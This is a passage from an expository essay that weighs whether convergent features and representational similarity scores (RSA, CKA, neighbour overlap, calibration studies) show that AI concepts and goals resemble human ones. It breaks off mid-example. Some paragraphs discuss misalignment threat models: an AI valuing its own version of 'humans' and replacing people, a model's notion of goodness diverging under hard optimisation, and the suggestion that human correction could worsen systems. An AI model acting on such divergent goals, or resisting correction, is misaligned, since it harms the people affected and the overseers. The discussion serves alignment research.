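# What Similar Features in AI Systems and Humans Show About Shared Concepts, Reasoning and Goals

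## Why convergence is taken as evidence that AI is not alien

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples until the network does well at a task such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. The trained network responds to each input with a pattern of internal activity, called its *representation* of the input, which researchers usually write as a vector (a list of numbers). A *feature* is a property of the input that an observer can read from the representation, such as an edge, a curve or the topic of a paragraph.

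Two networks that start from different random weights, and perhaps learn from different data, often develop many of the same features, although they could in principle have none in common. Some of these features resemble ones that neuroscientists have found in the brains of animals and people. Researchers call this tendency *convergence*, and some see it as a reason to doubt that AI systems are alien minds.

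*Alienness* here means the degree to which a system's concepts, reasoning or goals differ from human ones. A system may be alien in one of these respects but not another. A *concept* is a way of grouping cases that a system also uses to draw inferences and handle new cases, which makes it more than a feature. For example, the height of the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature of a room, but the thermometer has no concept of heat because it doesn't use the temperature to infer anything.

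### The alienness claim

The best-known statement of the claim that AI is alien comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect that outcome, which MIRI later edited and published as *AGI Ruin*. In item 33, he writes that an AI does not build its thoughts from human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

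The item makes two claims that are easily confused. The first is that nobody can read the matrices of numbers inside GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The second is that even someone who could read them perfectly would find "nothing that would translate well into comprehensible human thinking". Better instruments could eventually make the matrices readable, but they would not help if the contents had no human equivalent. Convergence is supposed to undermine the second claim.

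*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024), traced most of Wentworth's disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI to item 33. Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected AI and human concepts to overlap less when they involve actions, and much less when they refer to the thinker's own workings. His example is "easy to understand", which depends on the thinker's effort. An AI might have no such thing as effort, and might instead sort problems by which of seven families of methods solves them. Yudkowsky also counts human values and corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction from one's makers, among these self-referring concepts. Evidence about edges and curves therefore bears far more on the 2022 wording of item 33 than on his 2024 reply.

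### Features that recur

The opposing case, that AI is not alien, draws heavily on research into image-recognition networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) conjectured that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", and they called this conjecture *universality*. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them.

Researchers already accepted that the first layer of a network trained on natural photographs learns Gabor filters, small striped patterns that each respond to an edge at a particular angle. In deeper layers, Olah and colleagues found curve detectors, which come in families that together cover every orientation. They also found high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine detail on one side meets smoothness on the other, as at the outline of an object against a blurred background. Both kinds appeared in four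 different network designs. Some low-level features also recurred in networks trained on pictures of places rather than on ImageNet, the usual collection of labelled images. The high-low frequency detector is perhaps the stronger evidence, since the researchers had not expected any such feature and could hardly have read it into the network.

They called their evidence "anecdotal", which is fair, because it consisted of a couple of simple features in a handful of vision networks. They said that finding a feature first in an artificial network and only afterwards in a brain would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

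### Why different learners might find the same thing

The fact that similar features appear in AI systems and humans could be a coincidence of how the systems were engineered. It is stronger evidence that AI is not alien if there is a reason for the similarity. The usual explanation is that the same discoveries help any learner predict and compress data.

Edge detection shows how compression can lead to convergence. Certain cells in the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, respond to an edge at one place and one angle. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) examined whether the statistics of natural scenes could account for such cells. A program rebuilt small patches of photographs as weighted sums of basic patterns, and it learned the patterns from the photographs. It was penalized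 for errors in the rebuilt patch and for using many patterns at once. The patterns it learned were small, oriented and edge-like. Brightness mostly changes slowly across a scene and jumps at the boundaries of objects, so a single edge-shaped pattern can capture what would otherwise take dozens of separate pixel values. The same pressure toward edge-like patterns applies to any learner that must describe such scenes briefly, whatever its hardware.

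Networks trained to predict sensory input also develop features like those in the brain. Singer, Teramoto and colleagues (2018), in *Sensory cortex is optimized for prediction of future input*, trained simple networks to predict the next few moments of natural video and sound. The networks developed oriented filters like those of visual cortex and frequency filters like those of auditory cortex, and the better a network predicted, the more closely its filters resembled the brain's. Klavinskis-Whiting, Fristed and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex*, extended the idea from what cells respond to to how they connect. Their network, optimised to predict upcoming visual input, reproduced several of the cortex's wiring patterns.

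A gas illustrates the same point. Fully describing *n* balls bouncing without friction in a box takes 6*n* numbers, three for each ball's position and three for its velocity. Collisions magnify the smallest uncertainty in those numbers, so the original positions eventually become useless for prediction. But the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box do not change, so every learner predicting anything about the box much later has only the same three quantities to go on.

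*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) generalised from cases like this one. A *natural abstraction* is a summary of the world that a wide range of minds would adopt because of how the world is structured. The hypothesis has three parts: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information about the system that is relevant far away from it; these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought; and many kinds of mind learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth presented the hypothesis as a conjecture to test, though the tools to test it did not exist at the time.

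Some of the mathematics has since arrived. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them by different hidden variables. When can Alice be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's? They prove that two conditions suffice:

- *Mediation*: once the variable is known, *X*₁ carries no further information about *X*₂.
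- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out the variable.

Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately, for two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from either chunk, and once you know it, studying the molecules in one chunk doesn't help you predict those in the other.

Suppose Bob's variable also mediates between the chunks, as any full explanation of their connection must. Alice can compute the temperature from *X*₁ or from *X*₂ and get the same answer. Given Bob's variable, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so the two answers are too. Two independent answers that are always equal must be constant, so the temperature is fixed once Bob's variable is fixed. Bob therefore has the concept, even if he has no word for it. Without redundancy, Alice has no such guarantee, because Bob might use *X*₁ itself as his hidden variable.

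This guarantees translation between minds, but only under certain conditions. Alice and Bob must already agree in their predictions and in how they divide the world into parts, and for many pairs of variables no natural latent exists. Nobody has shown that concepts such as justice or kindness are natural latents, as temperature is.

The most ambitious version of the claim concerns whole representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name alludes to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences correspond to those shadows. The paper proposes three reasons for the trend. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Second, larger networks are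 more likely to reach the best available representation, while smaller ones miss it in different ways. Third, deep networks tend towards simple solutions among the many that fit their data.

Huh and colleagues also work through an idealised case. A learner sees pairs of observations and must tell those that occurred close together in time from random pairs. At its best solution, the inner product of two representation vectors (a standard measure of their similarity) equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the two observations:

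PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ]

This number measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. It depends on the events and not on the medium that records them, so a learner trained on pictures and a learner trained on text should arrive at the same table of similarities. The derivation assumes that each medium records every event completely and without ambiguity, which real media do not. They acknowledge in their paper that words cannot convey all of a solar eclipse and that no photograph conveys a belief in free speech. They limit the hypothesis to systems that must do well at many tasks, and support it with similarity measurements whose meaning is disputed.

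### Sharks, dolphins and squid

If the convergence is real, it could come from a shared environment alone or from a shared environment acting on a shared starting structure. In biology, sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but nearly the same body shape, because both swim fast through water. Squid hunt in the same water but look like neither. They lack a backbone, which evolved only once and which the shark's shape builds on. The shared shape therefore depends on both the water and the backbone.

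*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (Kulveit, 2026) applies the comparison to minds. A *convergent abstraction* is a summary that learners share because they faced similar data and pressures, and it may break when these change. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher at Charles University in Prague, accepts most of the evidence for convergence but denies that it shows the shared summaries are natural. The more of their environment learners share, the more concepts they should have in common. Creatures that share only our physics should discover arithmetic and persisting objects. Those that also live at our scale, of metres and seconds, should have concepts of containers and obstacles. Concepts of money and promises need something more, such as training on human data. Such training is a rival explanation for much of the convergence in today's AI.

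Kulveit's main example is the image classifier. It labels ordinary photographs as people do, but adding a faint, carefully computed pattern to a picture of an apple can make it label the apple a toaster with high confidence. Classifiers that must give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image make more human-like mistakes. For such a classifier to label a cloud as a mountain, the alteration has to add a dark contour and make the white of the cloud look like snow. The human-like grouping depended on a design choice, much as the shark's shape depended on having a backbone.

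The first commenter under the post asked why natural and convergent abstractions would ever differ, since the pressures that matter, to predict well and to save time and memory, are close to universal. The objection is reasonable, but Wentworth's own account suggests one way they could differ. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth concedes that not every mind uses every natural abstraction (people on an equatorial island may never need snow), but claims that natural abstractions have no near neighbours, so two minds that both have the notion of snow cannot have slightly different ones. Kulveit's classifier appears to have such a near neighbour, a notion of apple that is close to the human one but not the same.

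### The argument in four links

None of these works concludes from similar features that AI systems have minds like ours. Huh and colleagues make claims only about representations. Wentworth extends the claim to concepts, but says explicitly that we should not expect ordinary training to reliably point an AI at what its builders intend. Others go further. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, one speaker proposes that somewhere between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, language models went from merely mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good. The full argument runs as follows.

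1. Separately trained AI systems get high similarity scores, numbers that say how alike two systems' representations of the same inputs are, both with one another and with human brains.
2. Systems with high similarity scores share representations.
3. Systems that share representations share concepts.
4. Systems that share concepts reason alike.
5. Systems that reason alike have similar goals.
6. Therefore AI systems resemble humans in concepts, reasoning and goals, and are not alien.

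Premise 1 reports measurements. Premises 2 to 5 are the four links, and each needs its own evidence because it could be false even if all the premises before it were true.

Two features can have a high similarity score and still represent different things. Olah and colleagues describe a detector for fur texture and a detector for whole dog bodies, which would rise and fall together on most photographs despite being importantly different features. Similar representations also don't establish shared concepts, because a system may not use everything it represents. A speed camera's picture records the colour of every car, but the system that issues the fines doesn't need that information. Even with the same concepts, two systems may reason differently, as when two chess players both know what a pin and a fork are, but one calculates ten moves ahead and the other goes by the look of the position.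 Nor does having a concept supply a motive to act on it. A commenter on Kulveit's post observes that people have the concepts of egoism and altruism without being wholly egoistic or wholly altruistic.

Each link in the chain also adds uncertainty. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all four held would be about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). This figure is only an illustration, and real links can hold in part. A broken link would not prove that AI is alien, because developers might give a system human-like goals directly, without relying on convergence.

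### What depends on the answer

Universality would determine what kind of science interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, can be. If it holds in its strongest form, Olah and colleagues foresee something like a periodic table of visual features, which researchers could compile once and use for every new model. If it mostly fails, researchers would have to study a few important models one at a time and hope that those models stop changing every year.

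Wentworth considers a world in which human concepts have no faithful translation into an AI's internal language. The AI could not reliably understand instructions as the person giving them meant them. If it valued "humans", it would value its own version of the category, and might replace actual people with something easier to produce that also fit it. Interpretability research would find loose correlations that fail in new situations. Wentworth calls a 99 per cent probability of doom reasonable in such a world, and puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien concepts at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. If natural abstraction basically works, all the technical approaches that depend on translation become possible again.

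Kulveit's distinction matters most when people consider giving AI systems real power. Some observers of Claude Opus 3, a 2024 Anthropic model, suspect that training gave it a general and possibly natural abstraction of goodness. If they are right, handing decisions to such systems looks safer, and heavy-handed correction by humans could even make the systems worse. If the abstraction is merely convergent, the model's idea of goodness may match the human one in every situation tried so far but diverge from it once a powerful system optimises hard for that idea. Ordinary tests could give the same results in both cases, and Kulveit says he does not know which is true.

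## What similarity scores measure, and how much convergence survives correction

To compute a similarity score, researchers give two systems the same items, record how close together each system places every pair of items, and check whether the two records agree. They compare these relations because the numbers inside the systems can't be matched directly. One network might describe a photograph with 768 numbers and another describe its caption with 4,096, and nothing determines which numbers correspond. Even when two networks have equal width, there is no reason to expect them to store the same feature in the same place.

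Psychologists were comparing sets of relations before there were deep networks to compare. Nobody can check directly whether two people have the same experience of red, a puzzle that goes back to John Locke, but it is easy to ask whether both find red closer to orange than to green. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces this method to work by Shepard and Chipman in 1970. When two systems take different kinds of input, each item is a pair, such as a photograph and its caption, and each system receives one half.

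### Three scores

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) came out of neuroscience. With *n* items there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of items. RSA takes the distance between the two items of every pair in system *X*, does the same in system *Y*, and correlates the ranks:

RSA = corr( rank *D*ₓ(*i*, *j*), rank *D*ᵧ(*i*, *j*) ), over all pairs *i* < *j*

A representational similarity analysis (RSA) score of 1 means both systems rank all the pairs in the same order, from most alike to least alike. Rotating a system's vectors doesn't change the score, and neither does stretching its distances in any way that preserves their order. The score could therefore be 1 even if one system places a wolf and a husky very close together and the other places them well apart, as long as every pair has the same rank in both systems.

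*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) uses the sizes as well as the order. Subtract the average vector from every item's vector, and let *K*ᵢⱼ be the inner product of items *i* and *j* in system *X*, and *L*ᵢⱼ the inner product in system *Y*. Then

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √( Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *L*ᵢⱼ² )

where the sums run over all *i* and *j*, including *i* = *j*. This is the linear version, which runs from 0 to 1. Rotations don't affect it, and neither does enlarging a whole representation. The squares in the formula give the largest directions of variation most of the weight. Imagine two systems that share one direction with variance 10, while each also has ten directions with variance 1 that have nothing to do with the other system's. Half of each system's variation is private, yet CKA comes to 100/110, or 0.91.

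*Neighbour overlap* looks only at what is nearby. For each item, list its *k* nearest neighbours in each system, and take the share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

overlap = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*ₓ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵧ(*i*)| / *k*

The score doesn't depend on the distances to the *k* neighbours, their order, or anything beyond them. Two systems could therefore have perfect overlap but arrange their clusters of neighbours quite differently.

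Each of these scores reduces a comparison to one number. As Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, scores such as CKA do not identify which features two systems share, and they do not show whether either system uses those features.

### Five items by hand

The scores can differ widely on the same two systems. Suppose, for example, that a picture model and a text model each place five items along a single line. The picture model orders them by appearance, so it puts the husky next to the wolf. The text model puts the husky next to the poodle because people write about both as pets.

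| Item | Position in the picture model | Position in the text model |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0 | 3 |
| Wolf | 1 | 0 |
| Poodle | 4 | 4 |
| Van | 10 | 10 |
| Bus | 12 | 12 |

With *k* = 1, the husky's nearest neighbour is the wolf in the picture model and the poodle in the text model. The poodle's is the wolf in one model and the husky in the other, so neither animal matches. The wolf's nearest neighbour is the husky in both models, and the van and the bus are each other's nearest neighbours in both. Three of the five items match, so the overlap is 0.6.

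With *k* = 2, the husky, wolf and poodle each have the other two as their nearest neighbours in both models. The van's nearest neighbours are the bus and the poodle, and the bus's are the van and the poodle. Every list matches, so the overlap is 1. Both models group the same dog-like animals together but differ in which of them are closest to each other, and the choice of *k* determines whether the score reflects the shared grouping or the differences within it.

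| Score | The two models | Average if the items are paired at random |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| RSA | 0.83 | 0 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

### What unrelated systems score

The last column of the table matters because a raw score means little until you know what two unrelated systems would get. RSA averages zero under random pairing, since a shuffle sends each pair of items to every other pair equally often, but the other two scores don't average zero.

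For neighbour overlap the calculation is short. If the systems are unrelated, *Y*'s *k* neighbours of an item are a random choice from the other *n* − 1 items. Each of *X*'s *k* neighbours therefore has a chance of *k*/(*n* − 1) of being among them, and the expected overlap is

*k* / (*n* − 1)

With 1,024 items and *k* = 10 this is just under 0.01. The width of the networks doesn't enter into it.

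CKA behaves worse. If two unrelated systems each have *d* independent Gaussian (bell-curve) features with variance 1, and we record those features for *n* items, then an item's inner product with itself is a sum of *d* squares, so it is about *d*. The inner product of two different items is a sum of *d* products with random signs, so it is near zero on average, and its square is about *d*.

In the numerator of CKA, the *n* self-comparisons contribute about *d*² each, and the other terms mostly cancel. That leaves *nd*². In the denominator everything is squared and nothing cancels, which gives *nd*² from the self-comparisons plus about *n*²*d* from the rest. So

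CKA ≈ *nd*² / (*nd*² + *n*²*d*) = *d* / (*n* + *d*)

When the width *d* equals the number of items *n*, two systems with nothing in common score about 0.5. With 1,024 items and a width of 4,096, they score 0.8. All of this similarity arises because every item resembles itself in both systems.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They prove that the numerator does not vanish for independent features, and that chance CKA grows in proportion to *d*/*n* when *d* is small beside *n*, as the formula above also implies. They also prove that width inflates CKA when two systems do share a signal: with the number of items fixed, the measured score approaches 1 as width grows, whatever the true similarity. Trained networks vary mostly along far fewer directions than their width, so their chance scores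 are lower than Gaussian features would suggest, but the bias is still upward. Wider networks tend to be more capable, so width alone could explain a rise in raw CKA with capability.

### The best of many layers, and a shuffle to correct for it

Each layer of a network has its own representation, and nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model. Researchers therefore usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Huh and colleagues adopted this practice from research on how well models predict brain activity.

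Comparing every layer of a 24-layer model with every layer of a 32-layer model gives 768 similarity scores. If the scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the highest of 768 would be about three standard deviations above the average, compared with about one for the highest of four. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but deeper models still provide more scores to pick the highest from. Gröger and colleagues tested this with pure noise. Their simulated 128-layer models had higher best-layer CKA than their two-layer models, though none of the models had anything in common.

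Their remedy handles width and depth together. It goes like this for a vision model and a language model:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers on the true pairing of photographs and captions, and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each photograph gets a random one. Use the same shuffle in every layer of the language model.
3. Recompute all the layer scores and again keep the highest.
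4. Repeat this a few hundred times.
5. Pool the true result with the shuffled ones and find the 95th percentile, *τ*. With 200 shuffles that is the 191st of 201 values in rising order.
6. Report (score − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or zero if the score is below *τ*.

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if *τ* is 0.5, and 0.56 if *τ* is 0.1. The shuffle breaks the link between the two systems but leaves the networks' widths, depths and quirks unchanged, so chance scores can be estimated without a formula. Taking the highest score within each shuffle matters because the inflation came back when Gröger and colleagues corrected each layer pair separately and took the highest score afterwards.

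A calibrated score above zero means only that two systems agree more than they would if the captions were scrambled, which is true of any two systems that can tell animals from buildings.

### From Plato to Aristotle

Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 Wikipedia photographs through vision models and the photographs' captions through language models, then computed neighbour overlap with *k* = 10 for the best-matching pair of layers. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, in a roughly linear relationship. The group also compared 78 vision models on photographs of places and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

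The highest overlap between vision and language models was about 0.16. The two models therefore shared, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues asked whether the remaining gap is noise or a set of major differences, and left the question open.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first tried CKA and found "a very weak trend", even among vision models. It defends switching to a nearest-neighbour score by suggesting that exactly how similar an orange and Bill Gates are in a model's representation may not matter. That seems fair for many purposes. But the paper hypothesises a shared model of reality, and in its idealised derivation learners agree on all the similarities, including those between unrelated things. In a hybrid of the two scores, the trend became less clear as *k*, the number of neighbours, grew.

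Gröger and colleagues reran the experiment on the same 1,024 items with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairs, and calibrated every score. They then asked how strongly each score tracked the capability of the language model. For linear CKA the correlation fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it. For Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of vectors onto the other and measures what is left over, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. (These numbers describe the trend with capability. They are not levels of similarity, which remained modest.)

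A further test used a version of CKA that responds mainly to items close together. After calibration it showed no alignment, so the models seemed to match in which items are near each other, but not in how near. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic claim, since systems with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but the reverse does not hold.

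Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for why models might agree about which items are neighbours but not about the larger geometry, and it is favourable to the Platonic representation hypothesis. They model a representation as a sum of a few attributes plus noise. A husky, for example, might be furry, four-legged and domestic. An item's attributes are the same for every model, but how heavily a model weighs each one depends on its design and training. Items that share many attributes therefore end up close together in any good model, while items that share few can end up at very different distances. As evidence, they extracted sparse attribute-like features from many models and found that these often matched across models better than the original vectors did. They also found that language models and text-embedding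 models agree more about common English words than about rare ones, as you would expect if scarce data makes representations noisy.

Bangachev and colleagues doubt that the behaviour of random matrices explains why wide models get higher CKA. They argue that extra width gives a model more room to keep its attributes from interfering with one another, which makes representations genuinely more alike. This is a good objection to treating *d*/(*n* + *d*) as a description of trained networks, but a weaker one to the calibration, which shuffles the networks' actual features and does not assume random matrices.

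### Fifteen million captions

In a set of 1,024 assorted items, even a photograph's nearest neighbour may not be very close to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, suspected that two models could agree because the set contained no closer match. They kept the same 1,024 items as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections, up to 15 million photographs with captions. They used DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, and the language model OpenLLaMA.

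At *k* = 10 the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and at *k* = 1 from 0.058 to 0.001. The paper's example is a photograph of a car. In a big enough collection, the two models make sensible but different choices. The vision model finds another car in the same pose, and the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose.

Pairs of models that take the same kind of input had much higher overlaps in the same test, between 0.35 and 0.62. Overlap therefore doesn't have to vanish in a large collection, though it does when one model processes images and the other processes text.

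Overlap between vision and language held steady when *k* was kept at one per cent of the collection as it grew, about the same proportion as in the original experiment (*k* = 10 out of 1,024). Koepke and colleagues conclude that Gröger's "local" neighbourhoods were not very local, and that the agreement that survived calibration is about broad categories. The trend with capability also depended on *k*. In a collection of a million, better language models no longer matched vision models better at *k* = 10, but they did when *k* was one per cent of the collection.

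The team also extended the original trend to 55 language models, many of them newer. Against benchmark scores for reasoning and knowledge, alignment had levelled off, and the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing their average would have. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the original trend partly continued. It is hard to say which measure of capability is right, and the hypothesis does not specify one.

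One of the study's results suggests a problem with the score more than with the hypothesis. Real pictures and captions don't match one to one, since several captions can fit the same picture and vice versa. When the team added several generated images per caption, or several captions per image, overlap fell even at one per cent, because an image's nearest neighbours were now other versions of itself. Low overlap on data like this may only reflect how many close variants the images and captions have.

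To find out what vision and language models share, Koepke and colleagues used pictures from ImageNet, which have class labels, and had a language model write captions of up to 500 words. As a ceiling for the similarity scores, they used the agreement between two strong vision models given the same pictures. Vision and language models reached 83–92 per cent of this ceiling when measured by CKA and 51–58 per cent when measured by RSA.

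The gap between the two figures comes from the weight that CKA gives to large directions, as in the example with one big direction and ten small ones. Three directions carried 80 per cent of the CKA weight. RSA between vision and language was 0.75 with only those three and fell to 0.55 as the rest were added. The smaller directions were consistent among vision models and among language models, so they were not noise. Short captions did not cause the drop either, because lengthening them helped only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

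Koepke and colleagues sum this up as shared coarse structure with different fine structure. They borrow the word *Umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each kind of animal lives in its own perceived world. However, their results show that the models do share some fine structure. Among pictures of the same class, where only fine distinctions remain, agreement reached 77–85 per cent of the vision ceiling, well above the figure for all pictures together.

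Koepke and colleagues note that we should expect models trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories, so this agreement is less surprising than agreement on finer distinctions. It also doesn't rule out alien minds, since a system could sort the world into animals, vehicles and food as people do and still be strange in every finer respect.

### Which items, or how far apart

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) identified a flaw in Gröger's comparison, which is that the two measures differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. When one trend survives calibration and the other doesn't, either difference could be the reason.

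To separate the two, You and colleagues built a score that is global but disregards distances. It uses the *minimum spanning tree*, which is the set of links with the shortest total length that joins all the items into one network. The score is the share of links that two systems' trees have in common. In the five-item example, the picture model's tree links husky to wolf, wolf to poodle, poodle to van and van to bus. The text model's tree links husky to poodle instead of wolf to poodle but has the same other three links, so the score is 3/4.

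On the same 204 pairs of models, after calibration, tree overlap rose with capability much as neighbour overlap did. The two scores ranked the pairs almost identically (correlation 0.968). You et al. concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

Next they put the two sets of distances on a common scale and gave a shared link full weight only if its length was the same in both systems. With a lenient rule, both scores kept about 85 per cent of their value. When a length mismatch of about 10 per cent cut a link's weight by roughly three-fifths, the scores kept 35–39 per cent. When a mismatch of only 1 per cent reduced the weight by that much, the scores kept 5–6 per cent.

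Any stricter test lowers scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge, and it would be odd to expect two networks to agree on distances to within 1 per cent. More informatively, the rise in scores with model capability also flattened out. Better models agreed more about which items belong together, but the increase was much less clear for how far apart the items are. You and colleagues call this "structure over geometry". The same pattern appeared in models of video and text, and with a different distance measure.

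### The lattice reply

By autumn 2026, four studies of largely the same models had reached four different conclusions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) replied that much of the conflict is only apparent, because the studies apply tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of systems that passes the first must also pass the second. Two systems that agree on all distances must also agree on their order, and systems that agree on the order must have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. But systems can have the same neighbours and different trees, or the reverse, so neither of those two tests is stronger than the other. Tests ordered this way form a mathematical lattice.

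In its idealised derivation, the Platonic claim is that systems agree on all distances, which puts it at the top of this lattice. The evidence Huh and colleagues gave for it was neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom. Whether two systems "share a representation" depends on the test used, and a high score on one test supports only the claims at that level or below.

Shi and colleagues review the other studies and attribute the collapse that Koepke's group found at least partly to scale. An item's ten nearest neighbours lie much farther away in a collection of a thousand than in one of a million, so keeping the number of neighbours, *k*, fixed as the collection grows tests finer and finer distinctions. In their own experiment, median overlap between vision and language models at *k* = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 images. Overlap between vision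 models fell more slowly, and overlap between language models that differed only in their random starting weights barely changed. When *k* grew with the collection, scores stayed comparable.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since Koepke and colleagues themselves say that a fixed *k* probes finer detail as the collection grows. This scale effect is also more than an artefact, because models with the same training pass the finer test while models of different kinds fail it.

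The reply challenges the spanning-tree result more strongly. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. In the pairs that Shi and colleagues measured, they made up about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly repeats neighbour overlap at *k* = 1, which would explain why You's two scores tracked each other so closely. The remaining links, which join clusters and carry the global information, did match more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they match better in larger models.

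They also tested whether the distances differ because two models learn the same relations but stretch them differently. In a simplified world, Shi and colleagues prove that two common training objectives produce different distances in the same order, with a curve relating one set to the other. So even the idealised learners of Huh and colleagues have the same full table of similarities only if they share an objective. But in real pretrained vision and language models, a curve that preserved the order of distances explained almost no more of the mismatch than a straight line did. These models differ in which pairs are closer, as well as by how much.

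The most consequential part of the reply concerns Gröger's finding that global convergence disappears. Chance CKA has an exact formula under shuffling:

chance CKA = √(*P*ₓ*P*ᵧ) / (*n* − 1)

Here *P* is the effective number of dimensions of a representation, which is 1 if all variation lies along one direction and grows as the variation spreads out. (For Gaussian features *P* is about *nd*/(*n* + *d*), and substituting this gives *d*/(*n* + *d*) again.) Chance CKA thus differs from layer to layer. When the calibration takes the highest score within each shuffle, the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, and these may not be the layers that matched best.

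Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.4, and none of its layer pairs has a chance level above 0.1. Its calibrated score is about 0.33. A larger model has a best score of 0.5, also from layers with a chance level of 0.1, but it has another, badly matched layer with a chance level of 0.4. That layer sets the threshold, so the larger model gets a calibrated score of about 0.17, lower than the small model's, even though it matches better.

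Something like this seems to happen in practice. Shi and colleagues computed the correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models, within four families of models:

| Family | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibrating the best layer pair |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. It did not change the trend in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or end of each network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept the same sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

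That conclusion looks right, though the evidence for it is thin in places. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends each rest on three model sizes, too few for a trend to be statistically significant. Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibrating each layer pair before picking the best would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but it came out at −0.88.

The treatment of extreme values mattered as much. Huh and colleagues clip the most extreme values in each representation before comparing models, because language models tend to have a few enormous ones. With clipping, and with chance subtracted, the middle layers of larger BLOOMZ models matched vision models better, both in CKA (a trend of 0.70) and in neighbour overlap (0.84). Without clipping, the trends reversed to −1.00 and −0.92. The trend in neighbour overlap had survived calibration, but in this family its direction depended on clipping.

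## Why similar representations can belong to different computations

Measures of similarity compare representations, which are only an intermediate stage in each system. They leave out the *readout*, the rest of the system, which turns the representation into an answer or an action. So even if two systems score highly on every measure after correction for chance, they could use the representation they share to compute different things. Simple matrix algebra shows that this is possible, and that two systems can also compute the same thing from representations that look nothing alike.

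### A network small enough to work by hand

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W*₁ to get the hidden representation *h*, then multiplies *h* by a second table *W*₂ to get the output *y*:

*h* = *W*₁*x*, *y* = *W*₂*h*

Let the two tables be as follows, with a semicolon between rows:

*W*₁ = [1 0; 0 1], *W*₂ = [1 1; 1 −1]

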